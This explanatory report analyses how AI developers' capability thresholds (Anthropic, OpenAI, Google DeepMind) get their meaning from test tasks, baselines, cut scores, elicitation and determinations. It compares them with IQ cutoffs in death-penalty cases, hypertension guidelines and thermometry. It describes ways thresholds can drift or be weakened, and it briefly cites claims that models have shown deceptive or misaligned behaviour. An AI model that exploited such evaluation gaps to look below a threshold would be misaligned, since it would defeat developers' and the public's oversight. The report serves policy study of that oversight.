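# AI capability thresholds: how their meaning is set by test tasks and deployment decisions

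## What a capability threshold is and where its meaning can change

A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in words, at which an AI developer has promised to respond to a danger. Developers set these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies that pair dangerous abilities with safeguards. A typical promise is that if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must prevent ordinary users from getting that help, and must hold the model back until it can. People in the field call this kind of promise an if-then commitment.

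Developers tie safeguards to abilities because they do not know in advance what their next model will be able to do. Anthropic's statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit compares this to making cars when any new model might turn out to have a rocket boost. The carmaker would have to keep checking for one and have a plan in case it found one. Applying strong safeguards to every AI model regardless of its abilities would be expensive, and some safeguards may not exist when a developer needs them. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of refusals. At the time, nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse dangerous requests without making it refuse nearly everything.

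An if-then commitment delays burdensome precautions until there is evidence that they are needed, which gave the idea wide appeal. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry. Both groups could accept a rule that halts development if tests find dangerous abilities and otherwise lets it continue. METR added in brackets that the tests have to be accurate enough.

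Anthropic was the first company to adopt such a policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, advised on it. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, and committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever it lacked the safeguards that a model's level required. The company acknowledged that its higher levels described systems nobody had built, unlike the top biosafety levels, which cover existing pathogens.

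OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, among them cybersecurity and weapons. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it rated high or lower. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. All of these frameworks except Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's contain capability thresholds.

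The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body, compares capability thresholds with thresholds based on computation or risk. The amount of computation used to train a model is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger because better methods can produce a risky model with less of it. An estimate of the risk itself, such as the probability of a given number of deaths, would be the most direct guide. Aviation regulators use such estimates, but they have long records of how aircraft fail, and AI developers have nothing comparable. Capability thresholds are a compromise, since capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely related to harm than computation is.

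### From a feared harm to a safeguard

Suppose the harm a developer fears is that its next model will let untrained people cut off a large city's water by breaking into the computers that run the pumps. Real frameworks address very large harms. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, for example, defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

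The developer writes down a threshold: "The model gives an untrained person meaningful help in attacking a water utility." The *threshold term* is the wording that determines what counts as reaching the threshold, here "meaningful help".

The developer must then find out whether the model meets the threshold as worded. For weapons, the Carnegie Endowment's primer describes the experiment that would come closest to settling this. Researchers would recruit determined people without expertise, ask them to make and release a weapon, give the model to only some of them, and count how many in each group succeed. Nobody can run that experiment, or let volunteers attack a city's pumps, so the developer builds a mock utility network and writes twenty exercises on it. These are *test tasks*, constructed exercises whose results serve as evidence about the capability. How well the results support conclusions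 about the capability is called construct validity, a term from the theory of psychological testing.

Sixty volunteers try the exercises. Thirty have search engines, textbooks and free software. These are the *baseline*, the tools and knowledge the developer compares the model against. The other thirty have the same resources plus the model. The baseline group completes 4 of the 20 exercises on average, and the group with the model completes 11. The difference of 7 exercises is the *uplift*, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it.

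The result also depends on *elicitation*, the work engineers do before and during a test to get the model to perform at its best. They may give it extra tools, rewrite its instructions, or retrain it so that it stops refusing. Someone who stole the model could do the same, so a model tested without this work may look safer than it is. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore counted an ability as present if the best known techniques could bring it out for less than 1% of the cost of training.

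Before the trial, the developer fixed a *cut score*, the result it would treat as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. Suppose it chose an uplift of 6 exercises, which the model exceeded. In its first policy, Anthropic set the cut score for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help) at 50% success on a list of tasks. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that accounts for better methods, and aimed for a sixfold safety margin. This was meant to catch models early, so that one that only just reached the cut score would still be somewhat short of the real danger.

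After a model scores over the line, the developer still has to make a *determination*, a formal judgement that the model has or has not reached the threshold. The committee in the example might see that the uplift came almost entirely from the easiest exercises and decide that the help was not meaningful. It might also apply the safeguards without deciding, because it cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold. This is called *precautionary treatment*, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several developers did this in 2025. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, tightened its controls,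 and left the final determination for later.

A company can declare a threshold met before tests show that a model has reached it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared its threshold for AI-assisted AI research met because of what it expected from future models. According to a document from the day before, Anthropic's newest released model fell short of the threshold, though that assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, since the declaration concerns the direction of the company's research and the earlier assessment concerns a single model. But a reader who learns only that Anthropic has "met the threshold" will probably assume that a model passed a test.

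Finally, the *consequence* is whatever the framework requires once a model has reached the threshold. In the example, the developer offers the model only to security staff at approved utilities and protects the model file from theft. If the developer can do neither, it withholds the model.

### Four ways for the meaning to change

The meaning of a threshold can change in at least four ways. The division is this report's own, and no developer's framework uses it.

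A developer can change a threshold's meaning by editing its wording, for example from "an untrained person" to "a small team with some training", or from "meaningful help" to "decisive help". Anyone who compares the two versions can see the change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes a change of this kind from February 2026, when Anthropic replaced two thresholds for AI research with one.

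A threshold's meaning can change while its wording stays the same. Suppose the developer replaces the ten easiest exercises with harder ones, and the uplift on the new set is 3. The model used to count as giving "meaningful help" and now it doesn't. A higher cut score, a week of elicitation instead of a month, or a committee that starts to ask for stronger proof would have the same effect. Anthropic's first policy allowed for new tests: if a model triggered a test and an analysis found the test overly conservative, the company would write another before continuing training. Replacing a test may be right in a given case, but outsiders can check that only if the developer publishes the tests and the analysis.

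A threshold's meaning can change when the baseline moves, even if its wording and tests stay the same. Suppose the developer repeats the trial three years later with the same model and twenty exercises. The volunteers without the model now have new, free AI tools and complete 9 exercises, while those with the model still complete 11. The uplift has dropped from 7 to 2, well below the cut score, but a person with the model can do as much damage as before.

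One argument for letting the baseline move is that withholding a single model protects hardly anybody if anyone can get the same help elsewhere. But every developer can reason this way about the others' models, and then all of them release. Anthropic addressed this problem in a 2023 footnote, which said that a model's level could come down if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but that the company would not count the effect of other companies' language models. OpenAI later chose instead to fix the baseline for its biological threshold at the tools available in 2021.

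Finally, the consequence of reaching a threshold can change while the wording, the tests and the baseline stay the same. The committee still finds that the model has reached the threshold, but the framework now calls for a published report instead of a halt. Anthropic's February 2026 revision also included a change in this direction, since it dropped the company's commitment to pause. It seems better to count this as a change of meaning, because people outside the company mostly hear a threshold term as a warning, and the response it triggers is a large part of what they take it to mean. In the narrow sense, though, the meaning is unchanged, because the term still covers the same models.

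### Drift, correction and vagueness

Some of these changes are improvements. Suppose the water utilities tell the developer that their staff can run the pumps by hand, so an intruder on the network could cause a nuisance but not cut off the supply. The developer then narrows the threshold to attacks that also disable the manual controls. This is a *correction*, a change that better knowledge of the harm justifies. If the developer had made the same edit because a release date was near, it would be *drift*, a change to which models a term covers, or to what follows from it, that no one defended with an argument about the harm. Because the two edits could have the same wording and differ only in their reasons, comparing the old and new texts will find changes but not show whether they are corrections or drift.

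A threshold can drift openly, as when a developer announces that it is dropping a safeguard because its rivals have none. The developer's reason is competition, not the danger its model poses. A threshold can also drift towards strictness, if developers keep using old, easy tests that flag models that could not hurt anyone. Anthropic's 2026 revision is harder to classify, because part of its defence was about harm but not about what any one model can do. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers would take the lead, and that this would be worse for safety.

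Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave the pressure towards drift as a reason for the revision. The company said that because reaching a higher threshold could bring very costly safeguards or a pause, it had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. This does not show that anyone acted on the incentive.

Vagueness is a different problem from a change in meaning, though the two can look alike. The phrase "meaningful help" doesn't specify how much help. If two careful testers would have disagreed about a model in the week the framework came out, a lenient reading three years later doesn't change the threshold's meaning, because that meaning was never settled. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, found that the early frameworks "leave a lot of room for interpretation" in how to test for their thresholds. (He later led the work on Anthropic's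 2026 revision, so he is not disinterested.) He thought this tolerable while models were weak, because a model that fails an easy test is below the threshold on almost any reading. Once models pass the easy tests, somebody has to choose a reading. In 2023, OpenAI described its own levels as speculative and said that it would keep refining them.

A lenient determination is not enough to show drift. One would need to find a model that the term clearly covered under the earlier usage but does not cover now, or the reverse, or a consequence that changed while the term stayed the same. One would also need to find that nobody had justified the change by what they had learned about the harm.

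The question is whether threshold terms drift in this sense, at which step between the wording and the consequence this happens, and whether it matters. The exact sense of "Critical" might not matter much if developers will stop whenever they are worried, and they sometimes do hold models back without citing a threshold. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), for example, that it is keeping back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needs more time to meet its safety standards. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that such decisions can become ad hoc without thresholds set in advance. The agreement that METR hoped for between the worried and the sceptical also works only if both sides still recognise the terms when a model reaches the thresholds. California law now depends on these terms too, since it requires large developers to publish frameworks with thresholds and to comply with them.

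*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if people had written such commitments in 2020, they would have demanded a pause once models showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It says that models have since shown such behaviour or come close, so companies should pause now. This is weak evidence of drift, because nobody had signed those commitments and it is easy to guess in hindsight what people would have signed. It does suggest that what alarms people can change within a few years, which is a reason to look at thresholds that developers did write down. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising its framework, much of it dating from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. The original thresholds were guesses about future systems,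 but OpenAI already has a model, Astra, to which the revised ones will apply.

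## What happened to legal and scientific terms that were tied to a test

Courts, doctors and physicists tied terms to tests long before AI developers did. American judges use IQ scores to help decide whether a prisoner has an intellectual disability that bars execution. Doctors diagnose high blood pressure from a cuff reading. Physicists had to work out what a degree of temperature was before they had a reliable thermometer. In each case, people later changed the test or what followed from it, and recorded their reasons.

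### Rules, standards and measuring operations

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a family car, but studying the word "vehicle" won't settle whether it covers a bicycle or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general words *open texture*.

Hart thought the meaning of rules is partly unsettled because lawmakers cannot foresee every case, and so their aims are partly unsettled too. The people who banned vehicles from a park wanted quiet, but they never considered how much quiet they would give up to let children play with toy cars. An official has to make that choice when the first toy car arrives, and the decision makes the rule more definite. On Hart's account, the decision does not change what the rule meant, because the rule had not settled whether toy cars were allowed,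 whereas a decision to let in family cars would change it.

Lon Fuller, a critic of Hart's, doubted that a rule's wording settles even the seemingly plain cases. He imagined veterans who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it seems unlikely that the rule against vehicles in the park was meant to cover memorials. Fuller concluded that a reader always needs to know what a rule is for.

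Lawmakers can reduce open texture by using a number. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow compared rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, with standards, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. He distinguished them by when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while a judge decides the content of a standard afterwards. Rules take more work to write but less to follow and enforce, so they are worthwhile when the same situation comes up often. For rare and varied situations, it takes less work to wait and judge each one. The drawback of a number is that it reflects only what lawmakers knew when they chose it, so a limit of 55 miles per hour is too high when there is fog.

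The physicist Percy Bridgman took a more radical view, called operationalism, in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). He wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations," meaning the operations by which we measure it. Einstein had impressed him by showing that physicists had for centuries called distant events "simultaneous" without asking how anyone would check. Bridgman concluded that length measured with a rod and length measured with beams of light are, strictly, two concepts that share a name. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring had similarly proposed defining intelligence, at least to begin with, as the ability to do well on intelligence tests.

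The main objection is that if Bridgman were right, nobody could improve a test. If temperature is whatever a mercury thermometer reads, then a mercury thermometer cannot be wrong, and a better instrument would only be measuring something else. The philosopher Carl Hempel added that science would break up into as many concepts as it has instruments and lose the general laws that connect them. Even if this objection defeats his definition, Bridgman was right to warn that two tests with the same name may measure different things, so somebody has to check whether they do.

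### An IQ of 70 and the death penalty

American states may not execute people with intellectual disability, but judges disagree about how to tell who has it, most recently in the Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), whose opinions also describe the earlier cases. Before *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), a jury could weigh a defendant's disability against the gravity of the crime and still recommend death. The Court ruled this out in *Atkins*, reasoning that people with the disability are less to blame for what they do and that executing them would do little for deterrence or retribution.

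The Court drew on clinical definitions with three elements: intellectual functioning well below average, serious difficulty with everyday skills such as communication and self-care (known as adaptive deficits), and onset before the age of 18. It left the states to turn these into a legal test. Applying such definitions had already proved difficult at Daryl Atkins's own trial, where one psychologist put his IQ at 59 and another judged his intelligence to be at least average.

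Many states settled on an IQ cutoff. Test publishers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and, on most tests, the standard deviation is 15. A score of 70 is therefore two standard deviations below average, and about one person in 44 scores lower. Clinical manuals had long used "about 70" as a guide. Alabama's courts changed this to "70 or below", which is closer to what Kaplow calls a rule.

Florida applied its IQ cutoff most strictly. Its statute did not bar courts from considering measurement error, but the state's courts read it to mean that a prisoner whose scores were all above 70 could not present other evidence of intellectual disability. Freddie Lee Hall had seven admissible scores, all between 71 and 80. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court faulted Florida for treating the score as final, when clinicians would consider other evidence, and for ignoring the imprecision that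 the test's makers acknowledge.

The standard error of measurement quantifies that imprecision by estimating how much one person's score would vary if they could take the test many times without learning from it. If someone scores 72 on a test with a standard error of 3, a range of one standard error either side, 69 to 75, gives about 68% confidence. A 95% confidence range is wider, from 66 to 78. Florida had set a strict cutoff within a range of scores where the test could not reliably show which side of the cutoff a person belonged on.

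After *Hall*, a state could keep its cut-off at 70, but a single score slightly above it could no longer end the case if the range of error reached 70. Texas's highest criminal court then tried to narrow the range for a prisoner who had scored 74. It noted that he might have been depressed when he took the test and had an obvious reason to do badly, and inferred that his real IQ was in the upper part of the range. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Supreme Court rejected this reasoning. Because the range ran from 69 to 79, the Texas court also had to consider how the man functioned in everyday life.

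A score can also mislead because the test is old. An IQ score compares a person with a sample of people the publisher tested for that edition. Average performance in the United States rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it. Someone who takes a fifteen-year-old edition is compared with a weaker sample and may score four or five points too high. When the publisher tests a new sample, the same answers earn a lower score. Tomoe Kanaya, Matthew Scullin and Stephen Ceci, in *The Flynn Effect and U.S. Policies* (2003), studied schoolchildren who scored near the cut-off. Those who moved to a newly normed edition lost 5.6 points on average, and schools were more likely to classify them as intellectually disabled than children who retook the old one, although the definition of the disability had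 not changed. Courts have disagreed about whether to adjust for old norms, so the edition a psychologist used may determine whether a prisoner can be executed.

Joseph Clifton Smith's case raised another problem, which was how to weigh several test scores together. Smith beat a man to death during a robbery in Alabama in 1997. The radio station WHEE, in *Supreme Court narrowly spares ‘intellectually disabled’ murderer from execution*, reports that he has taken five IQ tests. He scored 75 in 1979 and 74 in 1982, when he was a schoolboy, 72 in 1998, the year of his conviction, 78 in 2014, and 74 in 2017. None of the scores is 70 or below, though the error range of the 72 reaches down to 69. A federal trial court called it a close case, looked at his schooling and daily life, and found him intellectually disabled. An appeals court upheld the finding. Alabama argued that the courts should have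 considered the combined effect of the five scores.

There are several ways to combine the scores. The median is 74, the average is 74.6 and the highest is 78. A more careful method, the composite score, measures how unusual the whole set of results is in the population. Few people score in the mid-70s every time, so the composite is lower than the average. If every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.85 (a reasonable assumption for IQ tests), Smith's composite would be about 73. One gets below 70 only by taking the bottom of the error range of his lowest score, and Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, showed why that is a bad general method. He imagined a pupil who takes a test every year. Nobody would think the pupil's IQ was 70 if one score was 71, one was in the 80s, and the other ten were in the 90s or at 100.

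So the dissenters' arithmetic is better if the question is what Smith's IQ is, but the justices disagreed about whether that is the question. Alito accepted that there is no "real" IQ behind the tests. He explained that a person's "true" IQ is the average score they would get over a long run of independent tests. This is close to Bridgman's view, since it defines the property by the test. The Court, however, had written in *Hall* that "intellectual disability is a condition, not a number". On that view, more tests give a more precise IQ but cannot show that IQ is all that matters. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed to the leading diagnostic manual, which warns that a person who scores above 70 may function no better in daily life than people who score lower.

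Alito replied that without a clear role for IQ, these cases become contests between expert witnesses, and that the lower courts had admitted the outcome for Smith depended largely on which expert they believed. Sotomayor answered that one of the methods Alito accepted also has an expert judge where the scores cluster. Experts disagree about whether errors tend to make scores too high or too low. Alito cited research suggesting that higher scores are more accurate, because tiredness or a lack of effort can lower a score while nothing obvious raises one. An association of disability specialists told the Supreme Court that when all of a person's scores are close to the boundary, the true score may be lower than any of them.

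On 21 May 2026 the Court dismissed the case without deciding it, by five votes to four. The Associated Press' *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama’s bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability* (2026) reports that Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett joined the three liberal justices in the majority. The appeals court's ruling stands, so Alabama may not execute Smith. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* still lists the treatment of multiple scores as an open question.

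Sotomayor's reasons for leaving the question open resemble Kaplow's. Nobody had argued for a particular formula in the lower courts, and in the twelve years since *Hall*, Smith's lawyers had found only 43 cases in which courts evaluated several scores. Alito counted 56 from the same list and called the problem recurring. Either number is small for a national rule, though a mistake in any of these cases can lead to a wrongful execution.

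A month later the Court declined to hear the appeal of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner. Totenberg (2026), in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case*, reported that Texas is likely to execute him even though experts for both sides had found him ineligible. The Court's refusal means that an expert diagnosis both sides agree on may not settle the legal outcome either, though it is not a ruling on whether he is disabled.

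A test has replaced the concept it was meant to serve when one result ends the inquiry and no other evidence can reopen it, as happened under Florida's rule. Anyone can check for this without a theory of intellectual disability, by finding a case with strong contrary evidence and asking whether the judge could consider it. In Florida, only a score above the cut-off ended the inquiry. A prisoner whose lowest score was 71 was automatically found not to be disabled, while one who scored 65 still had to show adaptive deficits and early onset. The strict cut-off could therefore err only by denying protection to someone who was entitled to it.

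### High blood pressure before and after 2017

A blood pressure reading gives two pressures in millimetres of mercury, the higher when the heart contracts and the lower between beats. *Impact of the 2017 ACC/AHA hypertension guidelines on antihypertensive prescribing* (Jafari, 2026) traces the American definition of high blood pressure, or hypertension. A national committee set the threshold at 140/90 in 2003, and the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered it to 130/80 in 2017. A reading counts as high if either number reaches its threshold.

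The risk of heart disease and stroke rises gradually with pressure, so there is no obvious place to draw this line. But the two associations did have new evidence from SPRINT, a large American trial. It found in 2015 that aiming for an upper number below 120, instead of below 140, reduced serious heart disease and strokes by about a quarter. The people in the trial were already at raised risk, so the evidence was weaker for giving drugs to otherwise healthy people with slightly raised pressure. For people between the old line and the new one, the associations recommended drugs only if they had another reason for concern, such as diabetes, kidney disease or at least a 10% risk of heart disease or stroke within 10 years. They recommended changes to diet and exercise for the others.

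Among 9,623 adults in a national health survey from 2011 to 2014, weighted to represent the country, 31.9% had hypertension under the 2003 guideline and 45.6% of the same group had it under the 2017 one. The share recommended drugs rose much less, from 34.3% to 36.2%. The 2003 guideline recommended drugs to more people than it classed as having hypertension, because it already advised them for people with diabetes or kidney disease at blood pressures of 130/80 or above.

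The treatment target also changed. Among adults already taking blood pressure drugs, the share above their target rose from 39.0% to 53.4%. Doctors therefore appeared to be controlling blood pressure much less effectively, although no patient's pressure had changed.

In 2025 the two associations kept the line at 130/80 but changed the recommended treatment. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* says that people at lower risk should now start medication if their pressure is still at or above 130/80 after three to six months of lifestyle changes. For example, a healthy 45-year-old woman whose pressure is always 132/82 did not have hypertension in 2016. In 2018 she had it, and her doctor would have recommended exercise. In 2026 she still has it, and the recommendation is medication if exercise doesn't lower her pressure.

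Two studies published within days of each other in January 2026 seem to disagree about how many people the 2025 AHA/ACC blood pressure guideline affects. *Shifting Thresholds* (Metlock, Nriagu and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of adults aged 30 to 79 who qualify for drugs rose from 36.4% to 36.6%, and described the expansion as minimal. *Implications of the 2025 AHA/ACC high blood pressure guidelines* (Sayed, Peterson and Navar, 2026) looked at the 180 million adults who were not yet taking blood pressure drugs. Under the 2017 guideline, 33.6 million of them qualified for drugs. Under the 2025 guideline, 33.2 million qualify at once, but the total could reach 52.6 million, 19.0 million more than before.

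The two studies differ mainly in whom they counted. Metlock and colleagues left out people who should take drugs only if other measures fail, the group for whom the advice changed most. "Minimal" is therefore a good description of the change in immediate treatment, but not of the whole revision. The 19.0 million in Sayed and colleagues' estimate is an upper limit, because it assumes that diet and exercise bring nobody below the threshold. The effect is largest in middle age. At 40, the share who qualify could rise from 13.5% to 34.4%, while at 70 it would rise only from 49.2% to 52.0%.

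A change in official advice is poor evidence of a change in practice. The 2017 guideline encouraged doctors to combine two drugs in a single pill for patients well above their target. Jafari compared prescriptions for treated patients before and after it came out, and found that the use of combined pills fell from 22% to 16%. The comparison had no control group, so it does not show that the guideline caused the fall.

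Applying the old and new rules to the same people, and counting both those who have the label and those who face the consequence, shows whether a revision affected the two differently. Comparing only the definitions would reveal the 2017 revision but miss the one in 2025, which may put millions more people on medication.

### Temperature before there were good thermometers

Judges can look at how a prisoner lives and doctors can count strokes, but the first thermometer makers had very little to check their instruments against. Checking a thermometer's accuracy requires knowing the true temperature, which requires an accurate thermometer. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, explains how physicists resolved this circularity.

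People first judged temperature by touch, which is crude but somewhat useful. The earliest instruments were tubes in which air or liquid expanded and contracted, with no reliable scale. Their makers trusted them because the readings mostly matched what felt hotter to the hand. People could then use the instruments to correct the hand. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in the same lukewarm bowl, the water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but the instrument will give a single reading.

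To number their scales, thermometer makers needed events that always happen at the same temperature, and they came to favour the freezing and boiling of water. But the temperature at which water boils turned out to vary. The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc removed the dissolved air from water and heated it to about 112 °C before it boiled. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society in London used thermometers to make the boiling point more reliable, although thermometers were themselves calibrated against it. The committee recommended placing the thermometer in the steam above the water, where the temperature was steadier.

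A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer can agree at the fixed points, 0 and 100, and disagree everywhere else. When the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads about 44. De Luc tried to find the better liquid by mixing equal amounts of hot and cold water, which he expected to settle exactly halfway between the two temperatures. Mercury came closest to that midpoint. But his test assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which nobody could check without already having a correct thermometer.

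In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed much less theory. He checked whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when he changed the density of the air. An object has only one temperature at a time, so if thermometers of the same kind disagree about it, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows the true temperature. The test can only rule instruments out, because inaccurate thermometers can also agree, as they would if they were all stuck at 20 degrees.

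William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature by the work that an ideal heat engine could do, without reference to mercury, air or any other substance. Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson and James Joule pushed gases through a porous plug and used the small changes in temperature to estimate how far real gases depart from the ideal. The corrections to Regnault's air thermometer were small, and most of its results held under the new standard, which also explained the rest.

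Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. People use a standard they know to be imperfect to build a better one, which then corrects the first. Physicists kept the same word because each new method agreed with the old one over most of the range where both worked, although a strict follower of Bridgman would have to say that each instrument defined a different concept. When physicists redefined the kelvin in 2019 by fixing the value of a constant of nature, they again matched the old standard, choosing a value that kept the unit the same size as nearly as they could measure.

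A community could refine its instruments until they agree perfectly and still be wrong. Chang accepts that nothing outside the process guarantees otherwise, and judges progress by criteria such as precision, range and consistency. This is fairly reassuring for temperature, because so many instruments and physical laws have to fit together, but less so for IQ. Smith's five scores stayed within six points of each other over 38 years, but the Supreme Court had noted in *Hall* that administering a test badly in the same way each time can also produce consistent scores. Consistent scores also don't show how much someone is to blame, and blame was the reason for the ban.

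Thermometry suggests a way to tell whether a revision is progress. The new standard should reproduce most of the old results, and any differences should be explained by something learned about the test or the thing it measures. The ruling in *Hall* meets this criterion well. It left the cut-off at 70 and reopened only the cases near it, for a statistical reason that the test makers accept. The 2017 definition of hypertension meets it only in part. About one adult in seven gained a diagnosis under the new definition, and the best evidence for the change came from people at higher risk than many of them.

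AI developers could make the same three checks. They could record whether any evidence besides the test score was able to change a determination. When they revise a framework, they could list which existing models gain or lose the label and the safeguards. They could also run the old and new tests on the same model and explain any difference. The counts will be less informative than they are for blood pressure, because only a few models are near any threshold, and moving one of them may be the whole effect of a revision. Developers also have a stake in the result, whereas Regnault had none in whether air or mercury made the better thermometer. A developer that writes the threshold, picks the test and pays for the safeguards is in a position more like Florida's, which kept its strict cut-off until a federal court struck it down.

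## Wording the threshold

How freely a developer can reinterpret a threshold depends on its wording. A threshold for misuse normally has five parts: an actor (the person or group the model might help), a baseline, a task, a degree of help and a harm. Developers don't label these parts, and they sometimes leave one out. Whoever decides whether a model has crossed the threshold then has to supply the missing part, often when the model is finished and waiting for release.

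### OpenAI's High threshold for biology

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The baseline is novices with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

The *actor* is the novice, whom OpenAI defines as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". That sounds more like someone who has taken university courses in biology or chemistry than someone who knows nothing at all. A developer that tested only volunteers without any science education could miss a model that reaches the threshold, because the model might help only people who already have some laboratory experience. OpenAI doesn't specify how much money or time the novice has, or whether they work alone. Anthropic used to be more specific. The version of its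 threshold in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) assumes attackers with funding and up to a year to spend.

The 2021 baseline excludes every modern chatbot, though strictly it includes GPT-3, which OpenAI was already selling access to that year. "Unlimited access" means the comparison group can use every database and program, including expensive ones. This makes the group stronger than most real novices would be, which makes the uplift smaller.

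The *task* is to create a known threat, which does not clearly include releasing it. Because the threat must be known, new weapons fall under OpenAI's Critical level, which covers a model that either enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can run the whole production process without a human. The wording also covers chemical weapons, but OpenAI says it will prioritise biological tests and use them as the indicator for both. A model unusually good at chemistry could therefore meet the threshold as worded without the tests showing it.

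For the *degree of help*, "counterfactual" is fairly precise, since help counts only if the novice could not have got it anyway. "Meaningful" does not specify an amount. "Enables" is ambiguous, because it could mean strictly that novices as a group go from being unable to make the weapon to being able to, or more loosely that more of them succeed. If two novices in a hundred could already succeed in 2021, a model that raises this to eight would not meet the strict reading but might meet the loose one.

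OpenAI's table lists the *harm* in a separate column, as a significantly increased "likelihood and frequency" of terror attacks by non-state actors. The threats concerned should be able to cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it, for example thousands of deaths, but the threshold sentence does not include this limit. A tester who had only that sentence might count a poison that could kill one household, because it is a known chemical threat. The harm column also refers to the frequency of attacks, which depends on how many people want to carry one out, and no test of a model can measure that.

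### The same slots in other frameworks

The table compares OpenAI's threshold with the two for chemical and biological weapons in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026. The last column gives Google DeepMind's equivalent, which the company calls a critical capability level, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in May 2025.

| | OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Anthropic, non-novel weapons (July 2026) | Anthropic, novel weapons (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (May 2025) |
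|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | A "low-resourced actor" |
| Baseline | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | None stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | None stated |
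| Task | Create known biological or chemical threats | Create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons | Design and deploy a new agent from start to finish | Use scientific protocols that have both peaceful and harmful uses |
| Degree of help | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables the task | "Significantly help" | Replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds | "Significantly assist", with a "substantial increase" in ability |
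| Harm | More likely and more frequent terror attacks | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | A mass casualty event |

Differences in the wording of these thresholds could change whether a model reaches them, though the thresholds are often treated as equivalent. The Frontier Model Forum describes its members' thresholds as slight variations on one idea, that a model should not significantly enable people with little scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. But Google DeepMind's threshold describes an actor who lacks resources, while OpenAI's describes one who lacks advanced training. An expert with no money fits only Google DeepMind's description, and a rich amateur who once studied biology fits only OpenAI's.

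The tasks also differ. Suppose a model helps a chemistry graduate make a known weapon but not deploy it. OpenAI's wording seems to cover this model. Anthropic's may not, because it joins making and deploying with "and". One could argue, though, that help with half of a task is significant help with the whole. The Forum's summary of the shared idea uses "or" instead.

Labels are a poor guide to which model is more dangerous. In May 2025 Microsoft's framework described a person with a science education as "medium-skilled", while OpenAI would call much the same person a novice. Both companies used the label High for a model that gives this person meaningful help with a known weapon. But a model could reach Critical at Microsoft by significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person making a known weapon, whereas OpenAI's Critical level requires a new weapon or full automation.

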